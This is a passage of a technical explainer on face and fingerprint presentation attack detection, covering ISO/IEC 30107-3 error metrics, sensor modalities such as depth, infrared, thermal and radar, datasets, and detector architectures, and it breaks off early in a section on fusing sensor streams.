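# Presentation attack detection for faces and fingerprints: how models combine sensor data, and how they can be attacked

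## What a presentation attack is and how detectors are scored

Biometric recognition identifies people by their physical features, most often the face or fingerprint. Phones, banking apps and border gates use it in place of passwords or manual passport checks. A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive such a system at its sensor, with a photograph, a screen, a mask or a moulded finger. The international standard for testing defences against these attacks is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually called 30107-3. It defines an attack as any presentation made "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The object the attacker presents is called the attack instrument, and instruments made by the same production method form a species. For example, all paper prints of faces belong to one species,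 regardless of whose face they show. A bona fide presentation is one in which a person uses the sensor as its operator intended, even if they use it clumsily.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the automatic check that separates attacks from bona fide presentations, and the model that performs the check is the detector. Many papers call PAD anti-spoofing or liveness detection. The term "liveness detection" is slightly misleading because an attacker who uses make-up to resemble someone else is alive, as Busch (2024) points out in *Presentation Attack Detection*.

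ISO/IEC distinguishes impostors, who want the system to take them for somebody else, from concealers, who want it not to recognise them, for example at a gate with a watchlist. An impostor has to get past the detector and also resemble the victim closely enough to match, whereas a concealer doesn't need to match anyone.

### One unlock attempt, from sensor to decision

Suppose someone raises a phone to unlock it. The sensor records an image, sometimes with depth or infrared data. The detector uses this recording to compute a liveness score, which estimates how likely it is that a real person was in front of the sensor. A feature extractor, usually a separate neural network, reduces the face to a list of numbers that describes whose face it is. The comparator measures how similar this list is to the template, the list the phone stored when its owner enrolled. If both the liveness score and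 the similarity are high enough, the phone unlocks.

```

stored template (D)

|

v
person --> sensor --> channel --> detector --> feature extractor --> comparator --> decision
            (A)         (B)         (C)
```

| Point | What the attacker does there |
|---|---|
| A, sensor | Shows a fake or altered face or finger: a presentation attack |
| B, channel | Replaces the sensor's data with digital data, so that nothing need appear in front of the sensor: an injection attack |
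| C, detector | Calculates a small change to the input that makes the model err: an adversarial perturbation |
| D, template store | Obtains stored templates, and with them a reference to imitate |

The order varies, and some systems run the detector and the comparator in parallel and merge their scores at the end. Marcel (2025), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, marks eight points of attack on a similar diagram, because every component and every link between components is a possible target. Busch singles out the capture device, the transmission of data and the storage. Attacking the sensor requires less knowledge than attacking the other points, because the attacker uses an object outside the machine and needs no access to its software. The standard covers only attacks on the sensor, so a good result under 30107-3 doesn't show whether a system resists attacks on data transmission.

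### Why a secret is not enough

A password protects an account only while it is secret, and its owner can change it after a leak. Biometric systems can't rely on secrecy, because faces are on public view, people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch, and neither can be replaced. *Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud* (Schuckers, 2025) quotes the security researcher Dorothy Denning from 2001: "It is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts." A stolen photograph should be useless because the system accepts only a sample taken at that moment from the living person it belongs to.

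The comparator cannot supply that assurance. It checks only whether the sample matches the stored reference, and a sharp photograph of the owner does match. Marcel's lecture includes test results for five face recognition systems running without a detector, which accepted between 87.8% and 99.9% of the presentation attacks. He adds that gains in recognition accuracy have made the problem worse. This makes sense because developers train a recognition network to give the same answer for the same person in bad light, at an angle or after ten years, and a network insensitive to those changes will tend to be insensitive to the difference between a face and a printed photograph. The lecture also describes real cases. In 2019 primary school children in China opened face-recognition lockers with a photograph of the locker's owner, and in 2011 a photograph unlocked a Galaxy Nexus phone.

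Adding a detector greatly lowers these figures, at least against the attacks in the same test. Four other systems in Marcel's lecture accepted 88.5% to 95.0% of attacks on their own, but 2.6% to 5.7% when their scores were combined with a detector's.

### How a detector learns from examples

Instead of writing rules for what a mask looks like, developers collect recordings, label each one "bona fide" or "attack", and let a program adjust a neural network until its output agrees with the labels. The network's input is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Over many successive layers, the network multiplies these numbers by millions of adjustable factors called weights and adds the results, condensing them into a much shorter list called the embedding. In the fingerprint competition that Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2026)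 describe in *LivDet2025*, embeddings could hold at most 512 numbers, and one entrant used only 128.

A last layer turns the embedding $e$ into the liveness score. In the simplest design it takes a weighted sum, $z = w \cdot e + b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In this fraction, $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The score is the network's estimate of the probability that $y = 1$, where $y = 1$ means bona fide and $y = 0$ means attack.

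Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is. This is the loss, and the usual one for a two-way decision is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln s + (1-y)\ln(1-s)\,\right]$$

For a mask, $y = 0$. If the network gives it a score of 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. If the score is 0.1, the loss is only 0.105. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this with the next batch of examples, many thousands of times. The network can lower the loss by using any regularity that separates the attack recordings from the others, because the procedure doesn't refer to life, skin or paper. The regularity can even be accidental, such as a different camera used to record the attacks.

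The trained network outputs a score $s$, which a phone must turn into a decision to accept or reject. The detector accepts a presentation as bona fide when $s \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more real users. Careful researchers choose it on a separate part of the data, the development set, and fix it before testing; *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes this procedure. A common choice is the equal error rate point, where both kinds of error are equally frequent on the development set. Choosing the threshold on the test data would make the detector look better than it would be in use, since no operator can tune a threshold on attacks that haven't happened yet.

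There are other ways to set the threshold. The organisers of LivDet2025 asked for scores from 0 to 100 and fixed the threshold at 50, which left calibration to the entrants. *Diff-IrisPAD* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) trains an iris detector on bona fide images alone. It also sets the threshold without any attacks, so that about 10% of the real irises in the validation data would fail.

### The error rates

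A detector can err in two directions, and the standard gives each its own measure. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attack presentations that the detector wrongly classifies as bona fide. BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of bona fide presentations that it wrongly classifies as attacks. For each presentation $i$, let $Res_i$ be 1 if the detector classifies it as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as bona fide. This is the notation in *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019). For a species $k$ with $N_k$ attack presentations, and for $N_b$ bona fide presentations,

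$$APCER_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}(1 - Res_i) \qquad\qquad BPCER = \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_b} Res_i$$

The index $k$ is needed because ISO/IEC defines APCER for presentations "using the same presentation attack instrument (PAI) species". To summarize results across species, the standard uses the APCER of the most successful species within a given attack potential, its term for an attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

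An invented test makes the reason plain.

| Presentations | Number | Wrongly classified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper prints | 400 | 2 | APCER 0.5% |
| Screen replays | 400 | 6 | APCER 1.5% |
| Masks | 200 | 80 | APCER 40% |
| Real users | 1,000 | 10 | BPCER 1% |

Across all species, 88 of 1,000 attacks passed, a pooled APCER of 8.8%. Masks, the worst species, have an APCER of 40%, which is the figure that matters if attackers can get a mask. The pooled figure also depends on how many attacks of each species the tester includes. If the tester had shown only 20 masks and 8 had passed, the pooled APCER would have dropped to about 2%, even though the detector was just as weak.

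In an ISO/IEC example, one system stops all attacks from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%, while another stops 85% of attacks from every species. The first system is worse in a security analysis, despite its higher average, because an attacker who learns of the tenth species gets in every time. It would be better only where something keeps attackers from using that species.

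Research papers often compress the result further, into the average classification error rate:

$$ACER = \frac{APCER + BPCER}{2}$$

In the invented test, the same detector making the same decisions has an ACER of 4.9% with the pooled APCER and 20.5% with the worst species. Published papers use both conventions. *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) uses the worst species. The formula in *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions* (2025) pools all attacks. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) also pools them, but acknowledges that the standard calls for treating species separately. Two published ACERs may therefore not be comparable unless they use the same convention.

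Even with the convention settled, the average hides which kind of error a detector makes. An APCER of 40% with a BPCER of 1% gives the same ACER as the reverse, though the first detector accepts two in five attacks and the second rejects two in five genuine users. *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) and *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020) both note that ISO/IEC 30107-3 deprecated ACER, and the latter names the 2017 edition. The 2023 edition does not include ACER among the metrics it defines or in its list of abbreviations. Some recent papers still cite the standard for it. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports ACER as "following ISO/IEC 30107-3", and *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar citation. APCER and BPCER do come from the standard. Sharma and colleagues are more exact, calling ACER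 deprecated and reporting it for comparison with earlier work.

For those who need a single figure, Busch, who convenes the ISO working group, advises against the equal error rate and the half total error rate, which, like the ACER, is an average of two error rates. He recommends fixing the APCER and reporting the resulting BPCER. BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100 are the shares of real users refused when the threshold holds the APCER to 10%, 5% and 1%. Suppose the operator of the invented system raises the threshold until only 10 of the 200 masks pass, and prints and replays pass at even lower rates. If the detector now refuses 90 of the 1,000 real users, its BPCER20 is 9%. A bank can use this figure to estimate how many customers it would turn away for that level of protection against masks, which it can't do from an ACER.

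### From the detector to the whole system

An attack that passes the detector still has to match the victim's template. IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, measures the two hurdles together:

$$IAPAR_k = \frac{\text{impostor attacks of species } k \text{ that the whole system accepts}}{\text{all impostor attacks of species } k}$$

If a presentation must pass both the detector and the comparator to be accepted, IAPAR cannot exceed APCER on the same attacks. It may be well below APCER if the fakes are poor likenesses.

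The LivDet2025 results for fingerprints taken by contact show that a system can score well on one measure and badly on another. One system had an APCER of 27.3%, a BPCER of 1.3% and an IAPAR of 16.5%. A second had a detector with a BPCER of only 1.0%, but the detector passed 96.2% of the fakes. The whole system accepted 50.7% of the fakes and rejected 18.8% of the genuine comparisons, those between a user's finger and that same user's template. A third had an IAPAR of just 0.22% but rejected 99.7% of the genuine comparisons. Because a system can achieve a low IAPAR by rejecting almost everyone, the 2023 edition of the standard added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate at the same threshold. On Orrù and colleagues' figures, RIAPAR is about 70% for the second system and nearly 100% for the third.

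### What a test without errors proves

Vendors like to report that no attack succeeded. How much this proves depends on the number of attempts. If each attack has a probability $p$ of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ for which so clean a result would still turn up one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

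Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 attempts and no success, the test rules out only rates above about 1%. With 20 masks and no success, the true rate could still be 14%. These limits also depend on the confidence level. The change log in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry association's rules for certifying biometric components, records a choice of 80% confidence in 2017. At that level, the 3 in the formula falls to 1.6, so the same 300 failed attempts rule out rates above about 0.5%, but with less confidence.

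In practice, the independence assumption is the one most likely to fail. Three hundred presentations of one mask are much closer to one attempt than to 300 independent attempts, because the mask's flaws and strengths recur each time. ISO/IEC therefore ties the uncertainty for a species to the numbers of artefacts and individuals in the test. The bound also applies to only one species at a time, so establishing it for ten species takes 3,000 attempts. By the standard's estimate, known materials alone would yield tens of thousands of fingerprint species, and even hundreds of thousands of presentations would leave the next new material untested.

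Attackers also practise, keep what works and drop the rest, so their attempts are not the random draws that the formula assumes. According to the standard, an APCER above zero proves only that the instrument can succeed, and a tester with more skill or patience may get a higher rate with the same species.

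## What face sensors measure and how a network reads each signal

A detector can tell a mask from a face only if the sensor records them differently. An ordinary camera records visible light, and printed photos, screen images and masks are made to look like a face in that light. Other sensors measure shape, water content, heat or the echo of a radio wave, which are harder to copy. Each kind of signal is called a modality, and the data that a detector receives from one modality is called a stream. Each modality reveals some types of attack and misses others, mostly for physical reasons.

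### Colour images and the pulse

When an attacker holds a photograph or a phone up to the camera, the camera takes a picture of a picture, which leaves traces. A printer makes colours from dots of a few inks and can't match the full range of skin tones. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the grid of the camera's sensor and produce wavy bands known as moiré. A mask leaves none of these traces because the camera photographs it directly. It may have seams or an unnatural gloss, but a well-made silicone mask shows few signs of an attack in a colour image. George, Mostaani and colleagues expect detection from visible light to become harder as cameras and printers improve (*Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network*, 2019).

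A colour video of a face also records a faint pulse. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, and each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, so the face darkens and brightens by a fraction of a percent. Remote photoplethysmography measures this change by averaging the colour of a patch of skin in every frame, which cancels much of the camera's noise, and looking for a regular rhythm between roughly 40 and 180 beats per minute. Paper has no pulse, and neither does a mask that covers the whole face. However, a replayed video can reproduce the pulse of the person in it, and an attacker wearing disguise glasses still shows a real pulse in their bare cheeks.

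The measurement takes time because a recording of $T$ seconds can separate rhythms only if they are at least about $1/T$ hertz apart, which is 6 beats per minute for a ten-second recording and 30 for a two-second one. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Searching Central Difference Convolutional Networks for Face Anti-Spoofing*, prefer single frames for this reason but acknowledge that video methods had been more accurate.

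### Depth

A depth camera gives each pixel a distance instead of a colour. Structured-light cameras project a known pattern of infrared dots or stripes and photograph it from slightly to one side. The nearer the surface, the further the pattern shifts sideways in the image. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the distance between projector and camera, and $d$ the shift in pixels, the distance to the surface is

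$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

Suppose a camera has $f = 600$ pixels and $b = 50$ mm. The tip of a nose 400 mm away shifts the pattern by 75 pixels, and the eyes, 30 mm further back, shift it by about 70. In a flat photograph facing the camera at 400 mm, the nose and eyes both shift the pattern by 75 pixels.

Time-of-flight cameras measure how long light takes to reach the surface and return. The distance to the surface is $z = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the delay. The same 30 mm between nose and eyes adds only 200 picoseconds to the delay, which is hard to time directly. Many of these cameras instead emit light whose brightness rises and falls millions of times a second, and compute the delay from how far the returning wave lags behind the emitted one.

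Either way, depth exposes prints and screens, however sharp their images. A bent photograph has a simple curve but no protruding nose. Depth is less useful against a worn mask, which has the shape of a face, or make-up, which barely changes the face's shape.

Depth data also depend on the camera. *A Dataset and Benchmark Towards Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing Under Surveillance Scenarios* (2021) reports a grid-like artefact in the depth maps of CASIA-SURF, a widely used dataset. A network trained on these maps may learn the grid along with the faces. The paper also introduces recordings from two cameras that measure depth in different ways, so researchers can test whether a detector still works with a different camera.

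### Near-infrared and short-wave infrared

Near-infrared light lies just beyond red, from roughly 700 to 1,000 nanometres. Cameras for this band usually have their own lamp, so they work in the dark. Phone and tablet displays emit visible light but very little infrared, so a face replayed on one appears dark or blank. Printed facial features can fade because some inks that look dark to the eye reflect near-infrared light. Some mask materials, but not all, reflect this light much as skin does.

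The contrast is stronger in the short-wave infrared, above about 1,000 nanometres. Water absorbs strongly near 1,430 nanometres, so skin, which contains a lot of water, looks almost black there, while a paper mask stays bright. Skin colour also matters less. *Multispectral Biometrics System Framework* (Spinoulas, Hussein and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements in which different skin types reflect light increasingly alike beyond the visible range, compared with a diverse set of lifeless materials.

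The absolute brightness of a pixel still depends on the lamp and the distance, so *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* uses the normalised difference between images $I_1$ and $I_2$ at two wavelengths:

$$D = \frac{I_1 - I_2}{I_1 + I_2 + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. In an invented example, skin has a brightness of 60 at 1,200 nanometres and 15 at 1,450, so $D = 45/75 = 0.60$. Paper has a brightness of 60 and 50 at the same wavelengths, so $D = 10/110 = 0.09$. If the light is half as strong, the values for skin fall to 30 and 7.5, but $D$ is still 0.60.

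The study recorded 51 people at seven short-wave infrared wavelengths, along with colour, near-infrared, thermal and depth images, to create the HQ-WMCA dataset. For impersonation attacks, an automatic search kept only two of the 42 possible ordered pairs of wavelengths, 1,550 with 1,200 nanometres and 1,450 with 1,200 nanometres. A network using the differences within these two pairs accepted no attacks and rejected 0.9% of bona fide presentations. A network using colour alone accepted 2.0% of attacks and rejected no bona fide presentations, so short-wave infrared had only a small advantage on this group. The test portion contained no paper prints and only 48 recordings of silicone masks. By the rule of three, the true success rate of an attack that fails 48 times in a row could still be about 6%.

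Disguises, which conceal the wearer's identity, separated the two signals much more clearly:

| Disguise | APCER, colour | APCER, short-wave infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 69.3% | 0.6% |
| Make-up | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| Facial tattoo | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| Wig | 95.2% | 94.7% |

The tattoos do not show up in short-wave infrared, so the network received what looked like bare skin. The glasses stood out in short-wave infrared because of their material. Neither signal helped detect wigs, which leave most of the face uncovered.

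Recognising skin is therefore a different task from detecting an attack. The same study adapted an older classifier that labels each pixel separately as skin or not skin, and averaged the results over the face. It accepted 99.8% of the disguises because most of the pixels did show skin.

### Heat

A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the long-wave infrared radiation, between about 8 and 14 micrometres, that objects emit because of their temperature. A living face has a characteristic pattern of warmer and cooler areas, which a sheet of paper or a tablet does not reproduce. Masks block much of the radiation from the skin behind them, at least at first, but they warm up on the wearer. The WMCA and HQ-WMCA datasets include some masks that were warmed before recording so that detection would not be too easy.

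Ordinary spectacle lenses block thermal radiation, so prescription glasses and glasses with printed eyes both appear as dark patches in a thermal image. George and colleagues found that the two looked alike in most of their streams, which makes the glasses with printed eyes unusually hard to detect.

### Radio and sound echoes

Unlike cameras, which collect light or heat, radar and acoustic sensors send out waves and measure the echoes. The radio echo depends partly on a material's permittivity, or how strongly it responds to an electric field, which is high in materials that contain a lot of water. The sound echo depends partly on acoustic impedance, the product of a material's density and the speed of sound in it. Silicone, latex and resin differ from living tissue in both properties.

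Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used echoes in *UiAs* because realistic masks copy a face's shape and absorb body heat, which weakens depth and thermal detection. To measure the threat, they enrolled a legitimate user on phones and tablets from four manufacturers, then had a second person make 30 attempts on each device wearing a mask of that user. Between 36.67% and 83.33% of the mask attempts succeeded, depending on the device, while photographs and screens failed on every device.

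One weakness of echoes is that the shape of a face affects them far more than its material does. In a pilot with three participants, a classifier using radar distinguished skin from mask with 96.41% accuracy on people it had trained on, but only 62.23% on a new person, where guessing would achieve 50%. With sound, accuracy fell from 93.25% to 56.55%.

The UiAs design removes the shape by subtraction. The radar and the loudspeaker sit side by side, so both echoes contain nearly the same facial geometry, whereas the material affects each differently. One network turns the radar echo into an embedding, $k_{radar}$, and another does the same for sound, $k_{sound}$. Further layers align the two lists, so that the same position in each describes the same facial variation on the same scale. A final small network, $\Psi$, processes the difference:

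$$k = \Psi(k_{radar} - k_{sound})$$

The shared geometry largely cancels. The system then maps $k$ into a space trained to ignore hair, spectacles and face coverings, and measures its similarity $s$ to an anchor, which is a reference embedding learned from clean skin. The liveness score is $\sigma(\alpha(s - \delta))$, where $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from the simplest liveness score, $\delta$ is the learned similarity at which the score crosses 0.5, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score changes there. Because the system compares everything with skin, its developers don't need an example of every mask material.

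Fourteen people took part in the main test. In the harder setting, Chen and colleagues trained on twelve and tested on the other two, and rotated the groups seven times.

| Test setting | Accuracy | Masks accepted | Real faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People also present in training | 99.38% | 0.67% | 0.58% |
| New people | 93.25% | 4.80% | 8.70% |

On new people, four existing detectors were between 49.80% and 56.10% accurate, and UiAs without the subtraction was 53.25% accurate, so the subtraction appears to work as intended. The result is still preliminary. Every mask presentation in the new-people test used the same customised silicone mask, so the 4.80% reflects one artefact on fourteen wearers. In a separate test with other materials, including latex and resin, accuracy stayed at 92.2% or above. Rejecting 8.70% of real faces would also mean turning away about one user in twelve.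 The study leaves sensors of different makes, and attackers who transmit their own radio or sound signals, to later work.

### Which signal exposes which attack

The entries below describe typical cases, based on the physics and tests above. A particular ink, screen or mask can behave differently.

| Signal | Paper print | Screen replay | Rigid mask | Silicone mask | Partial disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
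| Colour | Good: ink dots, blur | Good: pixel grid, moiré | Fair: seams, gloss | Weak if well made | Good for tattoos, poor for glasses |
| Pulse | Good: no pulse | Weak: video can carry one | Good | Good | Weak: bare skin remains |
| Depth | Good: no facial relief | Good: flat | Weak: face-shaped | Weak: face-shaped | Weak |
| Near-infrared | Fair: depends on ink | Good: screen looks dark | Depends on material | Depends on material | Weak |
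| Short-wave infrared | Good: little water | Good: little water | Good | Good | Good for glasses, poor for tattoos |
| Thermal | Good: no facial heat pattern | Good | Fair: warms up on wearer | Fair: warms up on wearer | Weak |
| Radio and sound | Not tested in UiAs | Not tested in UiAs | Promising, one small study | Promising, one small study | Not tested in UiAs |

No row in the table is strong in every column, which is the reason to combine streams. A "good" rating applies only to attackers who have made no special effort to fool that sensor, and researchers have deliberately fooled both depth and infrared cameras.

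### The main multi-sensor datasets

Most of what researchers know about these signals comes from a few collections of recordings, which differ greatly in what they contain.

| | WMCA | PADISI-Face | CASIA-SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 360 or 182 | 1,000 |
| Bona fide recordings | 347 | 1,105 | 3,000 |
| Attack recordings | 1,332 | 924 | 18,000 |
| Sensors | Colour, depth, near-infrared, thermal | Colour, depth, near-infrared, short-wave infrared, thermal | Colour, depth, near-infrared |
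| Attacks | Prints, screens, mannequin heads, glasses; paper, rigid and silicone masks | Prints, mannequins, several kinds of mask, make-up, tattoos, eye covers | Prints: flat, wrapped or cut |

George and colleagues recorded WMCA, the Wide Multi-Channel presentation Attack database, over five months, in seven sessions with different lighting and backgrounds. An Intel RealSense camera captured colour, depth and near-infrared images, and a small consumer thermal camera captured thermal images. The 1,679 videos last ten seconds each and show more than 80 attack instruments. Silicone masks (379 videos) and screens (348) make up over half of the attacks, while glasses, the hardest category to detect, appear in only 75 videos.

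Rostami, Spinoulas and colleagues introduced the PADISI-Face dataset in *Detection and Continual Learning of Novel Face Presentation Attacks* (2021). They built it with face sensors that Spinoulas and colleagues had designed. Lamps of ten wavelengths flash in a fixed order while the cameras record, all within 2.16 seconds. The dataset covers 37 attack species in nine broader types. The number of participants is 360 in the paper's tables but 182 in its appendix. The paper's experiments use only the colour images.

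*CASIA-SURF* (2019) is by far the largest of the three, with 21,000 videos. But its attacks are all photographs on paper, according to Yu, Zhao and Lei's survey *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), so even a perfect score shows only that a model can detect paper attacks. *Deep convolutional neural networks for face and iris presentation attack detection* (2020) notes that its participants are all Chinese. The dataset's successor, CeFA, has 1,607 people from three ethnic groups and adds screen and mask attacks.

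### From texture descriptors to convolutional networks

Before neural networks took over, researchers designed by hand the features that a classifier would use. The best known is the local binary pattern. For every pixel, a program compares the eight neighbours with the centre and writes 1 for each neighbour at least as bright and 0 for each darker one. Consider this patch of brightness values:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 40 & 44 & 40 \\ 44 & 50 & 44 \\ 40 & 44 & 40 \end{bmatrix}$$

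All eight neighbours are darker than 50, so the code is 00000000. In a uniform patch it would be 11111111. Adding 20 to every pixel changes neither code, which makes the descriptor robust to some changes in lighting. Printed dots and screen grids change how often each of the 256 codes occurs in the image, so the program counts the codes and passes the counts to a simple classifier, such as logistic regression.

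A convolutional network learns its features instead. Its basic operation takes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood:

$$y(p_0) = \sum_{p_n \in R} w(p_n)\, x(p_0 + p_n)$$

Here $x$ is the input image, $p_0$ the current position, $R$ the set of nine offsets in a 3×3 neighbourhood, and $w$ the weights, which training adjusts. The layer applies the same weights at every position in the image to produce a new map, and the next layer applies its own weights to that map. Early layers respond to edges and spots, while later layers respond to larger structures.

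George and colleagues applied both approaches to each WMCA stream separately. The figures are APCERs, with the threshold set to reject 1% of bona fide presentations in the development data:

| Stream | Binary patterns (image quality for colour) | Haralick features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 87.5% | 35.3% | 65.7% (greyscale) |
| Depth | 65.5% | 43.1% | 11.8% |
| Near-infrared | 29.4% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
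| Thermal | 16.4% | 24.1% | 3.1% |

Haralick features are statistics on which brightness values occur next to each other. Near-infrared gave the best results with these features and thermal with the other two methods, so the ranking of sensors depends partly on the method. The network's design also contributed to its poor result on greyscale images. It started as a face recognition network, and such networks tend to ignore the difference between a face and a picture of it. The team left its layers for greyscale images unchanged so that they could still be used for recognition. Another network in the study, which used full colour and was first trained on everyday photographs, accepted 17.2% of the attacks, although it rejected 5.7% of bona fide presentations. The 65.7% therefore doesn't measure what a colour camera can achieve.

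### A label for every patch

A network trained with only one label per image can learn shortcuts. Yu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a network that relies on the bezel around a screen, which will fail when the attacker holds the screen close enough that the bezel is out of view. More detailed labels make such shortcuts less useful.

One approach, from *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, has the network output a map of 14 by 14 values, each influenced mainly by one region of the face. For a bona fide image, training pushes all 196 values towards 1, and for an attack towards 0. The total loss combines the cross-entropy over the map, $L_{map}$, with the usual loss on a single output, $L_{single}$:

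$$L = \lambda L_{map} + (1-\lambda) L_{single}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ the two count equally. In use, the liveness score is the average of the map. The colour network in the short-wave infrared study worked this way. It did well on attacks that cover the whole face, but its results also show a likely weakness against attacks that cover only part of it. For example, disguise glasses might lower only 30 of the 196 values to 0, and if the others stay at 1, the average is still 0.85. To prevent this, the cheeks are also labelled "attack" in training, but they are real skin, so the network gets contradictory examples.

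The labels can also describe shape. Yu and colleagues train a network to turn a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels into a depth map of 32 by 32. The target for a bona fide image is a depth map of the face, which software estimates from the colour image without a depth camera. The target for an attack is a blank map. The loss includes the mean squared error between output and target, and a contrastive depth loss, which compares how depth changes between neighbouring points and so encourages the network to reproduce the relief of the face. The average of the predicted map again serves as the score. A blank map is roughly accurate for prints and screens, but masks have relief, so for them it is only a label meaning "attack".

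### Central difference convolution

Yu and colleagues also changed the convolution itself. Like the local binary pattern, their version compares each neighbour with the centre, but it keeps the size of the difference and learns the weights:

$$y(p_0) = \theta \sum_{p_n \in R} w(p_n)\,[x(p_0+p_n) - x(p_0)] + (1-\theta)\sum_{p_n \in R} w(p_n)\, x(p_0+p_n)$$

The first sum measures local differences and the second is the ordinary convolution. The parameter $\theta$ sets how much weight each sum gets, and Yu and colleagues use 0.7 by default.

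Take the patch above, with weights of 1 for the centre and its four direct neighbours and 0 for the corners. The ordinary convolution gives $4 \times 44 + 50 = 226$. The differences give $4 \times (44 - 50) = -24$. With $\theta = 0.7$, the result is $0.7 \times (-24) + 0.3 \times 226 = 51$. The table repeats the calculation for the same patch under brighter light and for a patch without any pattern:

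| Patch | Ordinary ($\theta = 0$) | Mixed ($\theta = 0.7$) | Differences only ($\theta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot, as above | 226 | 51 | −24 |
| Same, every pixel 20 brighter | 326 | 81 | −24 |
| Uniform 50 | 250 | 75 | 0 |

In every column, the spot changes the result by 24 compared with the uniform patch. The brighter light changes it by 100 in the ordinary convolution, by 30 in the mixed one and not at all in the one that uses only differences. Using differences therefore makes a pattern that might reveal a printed photo easier to distinguish from a change in lighting. Lighting can still affect the result, because light that doubles every value also doubles the differences.

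The operation adds no parameters, so the network has 2.25 million with or without it. Multiplying out the formula shows that it equals an ordinary convolution whose centre weight is reduced by $\theta$ times the sum of all the weights. An ordinary network could in principle learn the same filters, so the gain must come from steering the training towards them. Yu and colleagues report an ACER of 0.2% for their full system, which also includes an automatically designed architecture. They measured this on one test of OULU-NPU, a dataset of 55 people recorded with six mobile devices. Results across datasets were weaker. A year later, in *Dual-Cross Central Difference Network for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2021) called using all directions at once redundant and split the operation into two, one for horizontal and vertical neighbours and one for diagonal ones.

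### Detectors that use language

Newer detectors start from vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large number of images with captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and its training gives an image and its own caption similar embeddings. To use it as a detector, a developer writes two descriptions, for instance "a photo of a real face" and "a photo of a fake face", and checks which is closer to the image. If $c_r$ and $c_f$ are the similarities to the real and the fake description, the score is

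$$s = \frac{e^{c_r/\tau}}{e^{c_r/\tau} + e^{c_f/\tau}}$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score, not the decision threshold. For example, if the similarities are 0.28 and 0.24 and $\tau = 0.01$, the score is 0.98. Captions rarely mention whether a face is printed, so the original training did little to teach the model this distinction. Developers therefore train it further on attack data. Many also replace part of the written description with learnable prompts, which are numbers adjusted during training.

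*FMA-Net* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines learnable prompts with a module that generates depth and infrared images from a colour image when those sensors are missing. With only colour images as real input, it reached an ACER of 5.23% on WMCA, against 5.99% for the best competitor. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the modest gain comes from the prompts.

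Multimodal large language models give their answers in sentences. An image network converts the face into a series of embeddings, which the language model processes together with a question, such as whether the face is real. The model then generates its answer word by word and can include a reason, such as a paper edge near the ear. A developer can obtain a liveness score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "real" and "fake" as the next word. Gao and colleagues describe two strands of this work: benchmarks that measure how well such models detect attacks, and systems that combine detection with an explanation. They credit the approach with better generalisation and interpretability, but add that the problem of missing sensors remains largely unexplored for most detectors that use language.

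A model's stated reason for rejecting a customer could help a bank employee review the decision, provided it is the real reason. The model generates the explanation as plausible text, and may name a paper edge when the decision depended on the lighting. Detection error rates don't show whether the explanation is correct, so a tester would have to remove the paper edge from the image and see whether the score changes.

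## How several streams are combined into one decision

A border gate with four cameras must reach one decision about each presentation, so it has to combine their streams, which researchers call fusion. A detector can fuse raw pixels, embeddings or scores. This choice determines which relations between the signals the detector can learn and affects how much harm one misleading stream can do.

### Alignment in space and time

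Cameras mounted side by side view a face from slightly different positions, so nearer points shift further between the two images, as in a structured-light camera. In the earlier example, the nose shifted by 75 pixels and the eyes by about 70. Sliding the whole infrared image sideways by 75 pixels would line up the nose but leave the eyes about 5 pixels off. Exact alignment therefore requires knowing the distance to every point.

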